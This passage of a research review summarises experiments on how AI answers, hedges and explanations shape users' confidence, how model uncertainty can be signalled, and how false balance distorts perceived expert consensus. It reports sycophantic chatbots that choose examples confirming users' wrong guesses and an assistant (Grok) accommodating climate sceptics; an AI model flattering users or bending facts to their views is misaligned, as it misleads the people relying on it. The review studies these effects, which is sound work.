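Where money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering paid on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In study 2, people without the AI were right 33% of the time and wrong 46%, an average loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. People with the AI were right 17% of the time and wrong 81%, an average loss of about 38 cents.

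The money did make people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in study 3, and those with access to the AI got more answers right in all three studies. But the money raised the share of "don't know" answers by at most 9 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the money's effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this.

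In study 2, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. If these ratings are read as percentages, people with neither the AI nor money at stake were on average very well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 29.6 and 28% of answers right. People with the AI but no money at stake had a mean confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right. With money at stake, the AI raised mean confidence from 37.7 to 73.5. Part of the increase is because fewer people said "I don't know", presumably with little confidence. That can't be the main reason, because even if every "don't know" answer in the group without AI or money had a confidence of zero, mean confidence in the other answers would be about 36 (29.6 ÷ 0.83).

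Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers how confident people need to be before they answer. A simpler explanation is that this threshold stays the same and the AI's answer raises people's confidence above it. Someone who thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right should give it if their threshold was already below 75%. To show that the threshold moved, researchers would have to find that people with the AI answer at confidence levels where people without it say "I don't know".

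The researchers also argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but often got the others right. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect good advice about films. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right, though in that case the drop would mostly be a good thing.

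The researchers also counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so the scores don't fully reflect participants' doubt. Some participants may have hedged when they would otherwise have declined to answer.

### Becoming surer of one's own answer

A person can come away from a chatbot more confident because she believes the AI's answer or because she has become surer of her own. Study 2 can't separate these effects, because people rated their confidence only once, in whatever answer they submitted. Most had asked for advice on nearly every question and then answered incorrectly, so they were probably rating the AI's answer. To separate the effects, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw the AI's advice.

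Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, isolated the second effect in a task where participants supplied the answers themselves. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. Each person guessed the rule, rated how likely the guess was to be right, and then got another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. After three rounds, they gave a final guess and rating. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people assume something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

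| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People's confidence rose slightly even though nearly all of them were wrong. People who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence, as they should have, and were five times as likely to find the rule.

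A perfectly rational person can fall into this trap if she is mistaken about how the chatbot chooses its sequences. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20. Eight sequences fit "even numbers that go up by two", and 1,000 fit "even numbers". If the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, it has a 1 in 8 chance of picking 8-10-12 under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one, so seeing 8-10-12 should multiply the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 125. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, the sequence was equally likely under either rule, and the odds shouldn't change. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that when many rational people each receive sequences chosen to fit their guess, the guesses get no better on average, while each person grows surer of her own.

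Praise doesn't seem to be the main cause. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule, twice the rate with the default chatbot. People with the default chatbot did much worse than those who saw random sequences, but the difference from those who saw contradictory sequences was only just significant, in a one-sided test. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, which may distort the comparison of confidence. Nobody did the task without a chatbot, so the 5-point rise might partly reflect how people feel after thinking about any puzzle for three rounds.

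Jones's third experiment was a different test because students rated their confidence both before and after the conversations. When the adviser agreed with an early answer, confidence in that answer fell by 8 points on average. But the researchers had picked answers that students were already very sure of, so their confidence had little room to rise.

A hedge on the AI's answer can weaken the first effect, as it did in the medical experiment, but the second involves no doubtful claim to hedge. The sequence 8-10-12 does follow the rule, so "I'm not sure, but 8-10-12 fits" would express false doubt. It would be more useful for the chatbot to tell the user that it chose the example to match her guess, and that many other rules would fit the example too.

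## Hedges matched to the chance of error

Kim and colleagues added hedges to medical answers at random. Hedges should help more if they fall mainly on wrong answers, because users then know which answers to check. This requires the model to have some information about its own errors and to reflect it in its wording.

### What the default wording leaves out

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches users. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini on trivia questions. All three models are now well out of date. For the exam questions, model confidence was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on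 only 50% to 63% of them.

Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. One group of 122 read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read explanations in which the researchers controlled how sure the model sounded, and the "matched wording" column comes from their estimates.

| Model | Measure | Model confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, matched wording |
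|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

When one answer was right and another wrong, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four. Users who read the default explanations were more confident in the right one about three times in five, not much better than chance. On the exam questions, they also greatly overestimated how likely the answers were to be right.

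Some newer models are no better at hedging where they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.56. About 44% of all answers were wrong. The share was 64% among hedged answers and 40% among unhedged ones, so the lack of a hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

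Some of these guesses should have been easy for the models to spot. The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

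Missing hedges may be a bigger problem than misleading ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorts one Qwen model's "as far as I know" answers by the hedge words they contain. The model was right 80% of the time when it used words like "certainly", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers had no such words, and only 59% of those were right.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

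Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones had a median of 34, and the shortest version was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Users thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

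The researchers suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to produce text that supports it. A developer could instead have the model argue both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried this with 125 high-school graduates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Each person judged the model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were correct.

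| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the model's full reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, so it helped them tell the two apart about as well as two-sided arguments did. The paper concludes that only two-sided arguments help in this way, and that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, which is a sharper contrast than the figures support. Each figure rests on about 100 judgements and is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so the differences between kinds of explanation could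 easily be chance. Two-sided arguments did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, so they are worth testing on more people.

### Choosing the wording by model confidence

Steyvers and colleagues proposed a rule with two thresholds for conveying a model's confidence to users. An answer begins with "I am not sure" if the model's confidence is at or below the lower threshold, "I am sure" if it is above the upper one, and "I am somewhat sure" if it is in between. For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.46 would begin "I am not sure that the answer is".

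The researchers simulated this rule instead of having people use a system that followed it. They had shown each question to different people with all three levels of wording, regardless of the model's confidence. They then kept only the ratings from people who had seen the wording the rule required. For the answer with a confidence of 0.46, they kept the ratings of people who saw "I am not sure" and dropped the rest.

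In this simulation, users' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. The matched wording closed a third to two-thirds of the AUC gap between users and the model. With GPT-4o mini, users' confidence became better calibrated than the model's, which was too low on the trivia questions.

The simulation probably overstates the rule's benefit a little, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they then used to score it. But even averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC (0.65) and calibration error (0.20) were better than with the default explanations. A real system might also do better than the simulation, because the participants saw "I am not sure" on strong and weak answers alike and so couldn't learn to treat it as a sign of a weak answer.

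The researchers also asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and in doing so it sometimes rejected a correct answer. In one case, GPT-3.5 explained its doubts about option A, which was right, and then concluded that the answer was D. Part of the effect may therefore come from the content of the explanations. In a further experiment, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and 81 people rated the results. The simulated gains were similar, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

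### Why better judgement didn't produce better answers

People who saw the exam questions also chose an answer of their own. The matched wording did not make these answers more accurate, even though it helped people judge the model's answers.

A user can have good reason to choose the model's answer even when she thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose she concludes from a hedge that the model's answer, option A, has only a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, so if she can't tell them apart, each has a 20% chance and she should still choose A. The participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

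A well-placed hedge is therefore useful only if the user can act on it, such as by looking the answer up, asking someone or leaving the question blank. The assistant in the earlier example got 45 of its 50 "I'm sure" answers right and 30 of its 50 "I'm not sure" answers. A user with time to check 50 answers will find 20 of the 25 errors if she checks the hedged ones, but only about 12 or 13 if she picks at random.

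### Hedges on exactly the wrong moves

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of hedges that appeared only on wrong answers. They used recordings of a person and an AI solving a puzzle together by text. The person could see the target pattern, and the AI could see 24 pieces, many of them alike. The person described a piece, and the AI picked one and placed it. The AI was often vague about what it had done, sometimes just repeating the person's description.

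The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the UK, who played the person giving instructions. For each move, they chose whether to carry on or step in, for instance by asking the AI to undo the move or explain it. Only about 36% of the AI's moves were right. The participants were split into five groups of about 42, and most couldn't see the AI's board.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Right decisions |
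|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 | 42% |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 | 56% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 59 | 67% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 | 68% |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates and the share of moves that were right, 36%. For comparison, someone who rejected every move would make the right decision 64% of the time.

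With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without making the AI sound less sure. It helped because people could check it. If the target has a clockwise spiral and the AI reports placing a counter-clockwise one, the person can see the mistake.

The hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points. People given both hedges and descriptions did about as well as people who could see the board. However, the evidence for the hedges is weaker than for the descriptions, because the extra reduction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) and the researchers never tested hedges without descriptions. A hedge may have worked mainly by prompting people to read the description carefully, in which case it would help less when users can't check the answer.

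The moves the researchers did not hedge provide some evidence for this. The researchers hedged only about half of the wrong moves, and acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the other wrong moves also fell, from 51% to 37%, although those messages had no hedge. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%. Hedges on some moves apparently made people check the others too, and the descriptions let them do so without rejecting many right ones.

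A real AI couldn't copy this system, because the researchers used the answer key to decide where to hedge. The result shows how much users could gain from accurate hedges if someone found a way to produce them.

### Hedges from the model's own uncertainty

To test hedges that an AI could produce for itself, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model, in a separate prompt, how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads them over more pieces:

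entropy = −sum over pieces of (probability × natural logarithm of probability)

Entropy is 0 when a model is certain of one piece and 1.39 when it is evenly split between four. The researchers added a hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34, which is roughly when the model was split between four or more pieces.

This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so 42 hedges placed at random would have hit about 27 wrong moves. On the puzzles in this study, the model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

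People who saw these hedges accepted fewer of the hedged wrong moves than people who saw only the descriptions (41% vs. 57%), but also far fewer of the hedged right ones (49% vs. 87%). Someone who judged all 42 hedged moves would on average have turned down 4.6 more wrong moves (29 × 0.16) and 4.9 more right ones (13 × 0.38). The hedges made people more cautious, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People who saw the hedges also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves without a hedge (62% vs. 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance.

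Poelitz and colleagues write that such hedges can do more harm than good. The differences from the group given only descriptions are in that direction, but none was statistically significant. The hedges were clearly worse than hedges based on the answer key.

Further tests suggest why the model's uncertainty predicted its errors so poorly. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the model made more errors and its entropy rose accordingly. When they instead added pieces that looked like the target, the model made many more errors but its entropy hardly changed. It often switched to one of the look-alikes with almost as much confidence as it had shown in the right piece. Newer models have the same weakness but do somewhat better overall. In the image version of the task, entropy predicted errors with an AUC of 0.55 for GPT-4.1 (the model whose moves participants saw), 0.60 for GPT-5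 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5.

An AI that is uncertain can also ask a question, which the person can usually answer at once. When GPT-5 saw the pieces as images, it asked for clarification on 17% of instructions. It asked about twice as often on instructions the original AI had got wrong (22%) as on those it had got right (11%). GPT-5.5 asked on only 6%, with no sign that it asked more often on harder instructions.

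### Marking parts of an answer

When a long answer is mostly right but contains one error, a hedge at the start doesn't help the user find it. Developers can instead mark individual words or steps as uncertain, but they still need a signal that points to errors.

The probability a model gives to each word is easy to get, but it doesn't measure the chance that the word is wrong. A model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" gives each a low probability, although neither would be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment, run when few programmers had used AI, in which 30 programmers fixed flawed code from OpenAI's Codex. Highlighting the words and symbols to which Codex gave a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. The highlights often fell on new variable names and on correct parts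 of the code.

The researchers also highlighted the parts of the code that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. These highlights did help. Programmers finished in 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 with the probability highlights, and changed 65% of the highlighted code instead of 26%. They also passed more tests (50% against 30%), though that difference could be due to chance. As in the puzzle study, the successful version relied on people who had already found the errors.

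The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues also tested highlighted words, along with confidence scores for whole answers and for reasoning steps. The highlights again used the model's word probabilities, while the scores came from asking the model how sure it was. None of the three displays made users more accurate, and splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows that none helped users tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

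| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 4.25 |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 4.09 |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 4.16 |

Highlighting words increased acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less sure of their own answers. Some participants used the scores as intended, and one reported that "at around 50%, I had to really dig". Others noticed that the scores often didn't match the quality of the answers.

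The experiment fairly tests displays that developers could easily build today, but it is weak evidence on whether finer marking is better in principle. The researchers deliberately didn't choose scores for their accuracy, and the three displays differed in how they calculated and presented uncertainty as well as in how finely they divided the answer. To isolate the effect of finer marking, researchers would need to mark known errors at each level, as Poelitz and colleagues did with whole moves.

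Finer marking can also mislead users, who may assume that somebody has checked the parts of an answer that aren't highlighted. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns of this risk in its own method for marking uncertain passages. Methods like this often generate several answers and mark the claims that vary, so a false claim that the model repeats every time gets no mark.

### What targeting requires

A signal used to decide where a model hedges has to separate right answers from wrong ones. It matters less if the signal runs too high or too low, because a developer can rescale it. In the puzzle task, the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to its chosen pieces averaged 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right. Rescaling the probabilities cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, but they separated right moves from wrong ones about as well as before (AUC 0.64 before, 0.62 after).

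Developers will often need such a correction if they ask a model to rate its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports on models that rated the four options of a multiple-choice question one at a time. The ratings should add up to 100%, but they totaled 135% to 243% when the user had supplied the answers and 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

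Users can learn to correct for an AI's over- or underconfidence themselves if they find out which answers were right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was most common, with only its stated confidence to go on. Over fifty rounds with an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. They did as well with an underconfident AI. But they had two advantages that chatbot users rarely have: the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, and they learned the result after every round.

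The confidence signal also has to be better when the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and its confidence has an AUC of 0.78, like GPT-4o mini's on the trivia questions. Assume that confidence follows one bell curve for the right answers and another, equally wide, for the wrong ones. If the developer requires at least half of the hedged answers to be wrong, the model can hedge only about 2 of its 50 wrong answers. If the developer requires only one in five to be wrong, the model can hedge about 19 wrong answers, but it will also hedge about 75 right ones.

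Those 94 hedges could still be useful, since checking 94 answers at random would find only about 5 errors. But four out of five of the hedged answers would be right, so users would gain only if they checked them instead of rejecting them. "I'm not sure" may therefore be the wrong phrase. A hedge such as "This is probably right, but check the dose" would be closer to the actual odds and would tell the user what to check.

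## Doubt and false balance where experts agree

"Experts disagree about this" is true whether they split 97 to 3 or 50 to 50. A reader who doesn't know the split has to guess it, and the writer's decision to mention the disagreement is one clue that it is substantial.

Suppose a reader thinks experts are as likely to be split 95–5 as evenly. She expects writers to mention the dissenters 20% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. When she reads that experts disagree, she should raise the chance of an even split from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. But if this writer mentions dissenters on every topic, out of fairness or caution, the remark isn't evidence for either split and the chance should stay at 50%. If she doesn't know about the writer's habit, she will be misled even though her reasoning is sound.

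Stating the split ought to solve the problem, since the reader then has nothing to guess. It helps, but not completely.

### Two comments next to a vote count

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) used four statements that a University of Chicago panel of leading economists had voted on. Each of the 393 US participants saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side. On the carbon tax, for example, one economist wrote "This is as clear as economics gets", while another thought no feasible tax would be large enough.

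| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random experts share a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Surge pricing for taxis raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes low-skilled jobs noticeably harder to find | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

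The last column is calculated from the votes. For the carbon tax, it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.87. The comments should not change these figures, because participants knew that one comment came from each side, which is possible even with a single dissenter.

Participants rated how much the experts agreed, estimated the chance in the last column, and predicted how many of 20 further experts would agree with the statement. When the three answers were combined, reading the comments narrowed the gap between answers on high-consensus and low-consensus issues (p = 0.001). Nearly all of the change was on the high-consensus issues, where people who read the comments saw less agreement. Showing the comments before or after the votes made no difference. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's answers, and it was not significant on the question about 20 further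 experts alone.

The comments also made it harder for people to judge whether the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. This effect could matter more than the effect on ratings, though a reader may reasonably hesitate over a policy after reading a good argument against it. But not all of these dissents were strong. The economist who disagreed about surge pricing called it "probably a good policy".

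Koehler found the same blurring with films. In three experiments, people saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten films had received, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Five films had mostly positive reviews, and critics were divided on the other five. One group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews.

| Experiment | Gap between good and mediocre films, counts only | Gap, counts and opposing excerpts | Effect on discrimination (standard deviations) |
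|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 35.4 points | 34.3 points | 0.29 |
| 1b | 33.2 points | 32.8 points | 0.35 |
| 1c | 35.1 points | 30.5 points | 0.59 |

The last column adjusts for how each person used the scale. Measured in points, the excerpts made little difference in the first two experiments and more in 1c, where people had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. The effect could be larger outside a laboratory, because readers may well pay more attention to a quotation than to a count.

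People in experiment 1c who had read the opposing excerpts also thought critics agreed less in general, by about one standard deviation. This difference is probably inflated, because the question asked about "the review information" they had seen, and they had just read ten pairs of reviews that contradicted each other.

Koehler suggests several explanations. People may give a dissenter's argument full weight even when they know why it was chosen, or they may picture one person on each side and move towards a view in between. Conflict may also make them feel unsure in general. His experiments don't separate these explanations.

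### Stating the weight of evidence

Climate change is the usual example of false balance. In three experiments reported in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of the expert consensus on it, even when the consensus view was also presented and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement about where the weight of evidence lay, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

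This seems to contradict Koehler, whose participants had the exact votes and still saw less agreement. Both results can be true if the comparisons differ. Suppose people would guess that 70% of experts agree if they read nothing, 60% after reading a contrarian, 90% after reading a statement of the true figure, and 85% after reading both. Reading both would then leave their estimate higher than reading nothing, but lower than reading the statement alone. Koehler's result corresponds to the drop from 90% to 85%, since everyone in his experiments saw the votes. Imundo and Rapp's improvement must be relative to beliefs without the statement.

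Other experiments also suggest that remedies for false balance only partly work. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies*, a 2016 experiment on news coverage, found that describing where experts stand removed some of the uncertainty caused by conflicting claims. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, Han, Snook and Day (2026) had 307 people read that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Adding three comments from an expert on each side lowered perceived consensus and support for policies consistent with the experts' view. A warning about the "fake debate" tactic had minimal effect, but with about 60 people in each of five groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Most participants already believed that body language reveals lies, so the dissenting expert was agreeing with them.

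In February 2021, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines. When they asked 2,101 members of the public to guess this share, the average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%. Most believed that doctors were divided, rather than almost all for or almost all against the vaccines. The researchers suspect that balanced media coverage caused this misperception, but they didn't test that.

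Half of the public sample then saw charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimate of doctors' trust was only 5 percentage points higher than that of people who hadn't seen the charts, so most of the error remained. Yet the charts produced a lasting increase in vaccination over the following nine months.

Correcting people's beliefs about what experts think doesn't always change their own views. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that, in studies run in December 2021, people who perceived more expert consensus supported vaccination more, but it found no evidence that the perception caused the support. Vaccines had been widely available for months by then, and many of the people a survey of doctors could have swayed had presumably made up their minds.

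### Ranges, gaps and disagreement

Telling readers that experts disagree seems to reduce belief more than other ways of admitting uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 papers with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, and sorted them by four kinds of uncertainty. The counts below include only papers in which they found a significant overall effect on outcomes such as belief, trust or intentions. Many other papers showed no effect, or effects only in some groups.

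| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Papers with positive effects | Papers with negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | "A rise of 7–15 cm" | 7 | 0 |
| Gaps in knowledge ("deficient") | "More research is still needed" | 6 | 7 |
| Disagreement ("consensus") | "Scientists are divided over this" | 0 | 17 |
| Science in general ("scientific") | "This is the best available, but may change" | 2 | 1 |

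The two zeros slightly overstate the contrast between ranges and disagreement. The review's own table lists a 1995 paper in which ranges raised trust in a source but lowered its perceived expertise, and a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of the science. Later work on statistics also found small losses of trust from ranges. Counting significant results also ignores the size of the effects, and many of the samples were small. Still, the contrast is large enough to hold despite these problems, and it agrees with the later meta-analysis by Guo and colleagues.

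Gustafson and Rice suggest that the contrast arises because disagreement is the only one of the four that gives the reader evidence against the claim. A range of 7–15 cm still means that the sea will rise, but "scientists are divided over whether the sea will rise" means that some people who have studied the question think it won't.

However, a "negative" effect in this review isn't necessarily harmful. In several of the 17 papers, the effect was that people thought the experts were less certain, which is the right response if the experts really are divided. It is a mistake when the message exaggerates the division, as in the studies that paired the evidence on vaccines with the discredited claim that they cause autism.

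The effect of disagreement also depends on the topic. In their own experiment with more than 2,200 people, Gustafson and Rice (*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, 2019) found that disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for labels on genetically modified food or for machinery hazards. The other three kinds of uncertainty had no significant effects on any topic.

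"It's debated" is a poor substitute for "I'm not sure" or "the estimates range from 7 to 15 cm". A language model that uses "it's debated" to express its own doubt misleads the reader about whether experts agree.

### The cost of overstating agreement

Leaving out dissenters avoids false balance, but it misleads readers when the disagreement is real. An apparent consensus can also misrepresent the evidence. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 perspective article, argues that if scientists discourage unwelcome findings, the published literature can favour a claim that most of the research contradicts. Suppose 40 studies find that a treatment works and 60 find that it doesn't, and researchers publish half of the favourable results but only a tenth of the others. Readers will find 20 studies for the treatment and 6 against, so 77% of the published studies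 will favour it. An honest summary of those papers, by a person or a model, would wrongly suggest that most of the research supports the treatment.

The best evidence on what happens when the truth emerges concerns overstated certainty, a related but different problem. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues mentioned earlier, some of the 328 participants heard that the vaccine was "60% effective" and would end restrictions. Others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%.

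At first, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the correction, trust was 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who heard the certain version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, though the final difference between the groups was not quite significant. The cautious official lost less trust despite also being wrong, since 40% lies outside the range.

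A survey of 763 Germans who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines suggests that something similar happened outside the laboratory. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) asked respondents how statements by scientists and politicians had affected their view of vaccines in general. More than half reported no change, 12% had become more open-minded and 35% more sceptical. Of those who had become more sceptical, 91% said the communication had been hard to understand. The reasons they most often ranked first were that claims about the pandemic hadn't come true (37%) and that many vaccinated people caught COVID-19 despite the promised 90% effectiveness (35%).

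These people were already hesitant, and they may have been justifying a view they would have held anyway. The survey also had no comparison group that had received franker information. When respondents chose the most trustworthy of four messages, 28% picked the one that gave both benefits and harms in absolute numbers, and 29% picked one that mentioned only the 90%. So, as in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, candour did not increase trust in advance.

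Neither study tested a source that hid a real disagreement among experts. The penalty for that would probably be at least as large, because people may forgive a mistaken estimate but see concealment as dishonest.

Stressing a real consensus can also backfire. Gustafson and Rice describe a 2014 study by Aklin and Urpelainen that varied the stated share of experts who agreed about an environmental policy, such as 60%, 80% or 98%. More agreement increased support for the policy only among people who already trusted scientists. It reduced support among people with little trust in scientists, possibly because they saw near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

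A speaker can often avoid both errors, since experts can agree on one part of a question and not on another. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, but their estimates of how much it will warm vary. The cautious official drew a similar distinction by admitting that the vaccine's effectiveness was uncertain and then calling it "the best available option".

### AI answers to settled questions

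Nobody seems to have repeated Koehler's experiment with an AI-written summary. The nearest test is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). Its AI summaries appeared above or among the search results and stressed either the benefits or the harms in a debated health question. They shifted people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies, especially if people knew little about the topic or trusted AI more. But each summary took a side, so the study didn't test the effect of a falsely balanced one.

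An older experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), measured the effect of an AI's doubt about false claims. The researchers showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 political headlines, half of them false, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Its doubt made people 9 percentage points more likely to believe those two (95% interval 2 to 16).

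A hedge on a false claim can therefore raise belief in it, if people would otherwise have dismissed it. ChatGPT's wording may have contributed, since its unsure answers often began "It is possible that". Readers also had some reason to respond this way, because ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and only two false ones. The finding about false claims rests on those two headlines, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

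Current assistants mostly don't treat settled science as an open question. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk, asked six assistants about climate change and pressed them for a direct answer. Five held to the scientific consensus regardless of the user's politics. The sixth, xAI's Grok, accommodated climate sceptics.

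In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) added expressions of doubt to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to test whether three small open models from 2024 or earlier would retreat into false balance. None of them did so on climate change, and Llama used phrases asserting the consensus almost three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical. With myths about vaccines, however, it used such phrases slightly less often for sceptics, so its firmness on one settled question did not guarantee firmness on another. Over five rounds of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's corrections of myths became firmer, but its statements of basic facts became weaker.

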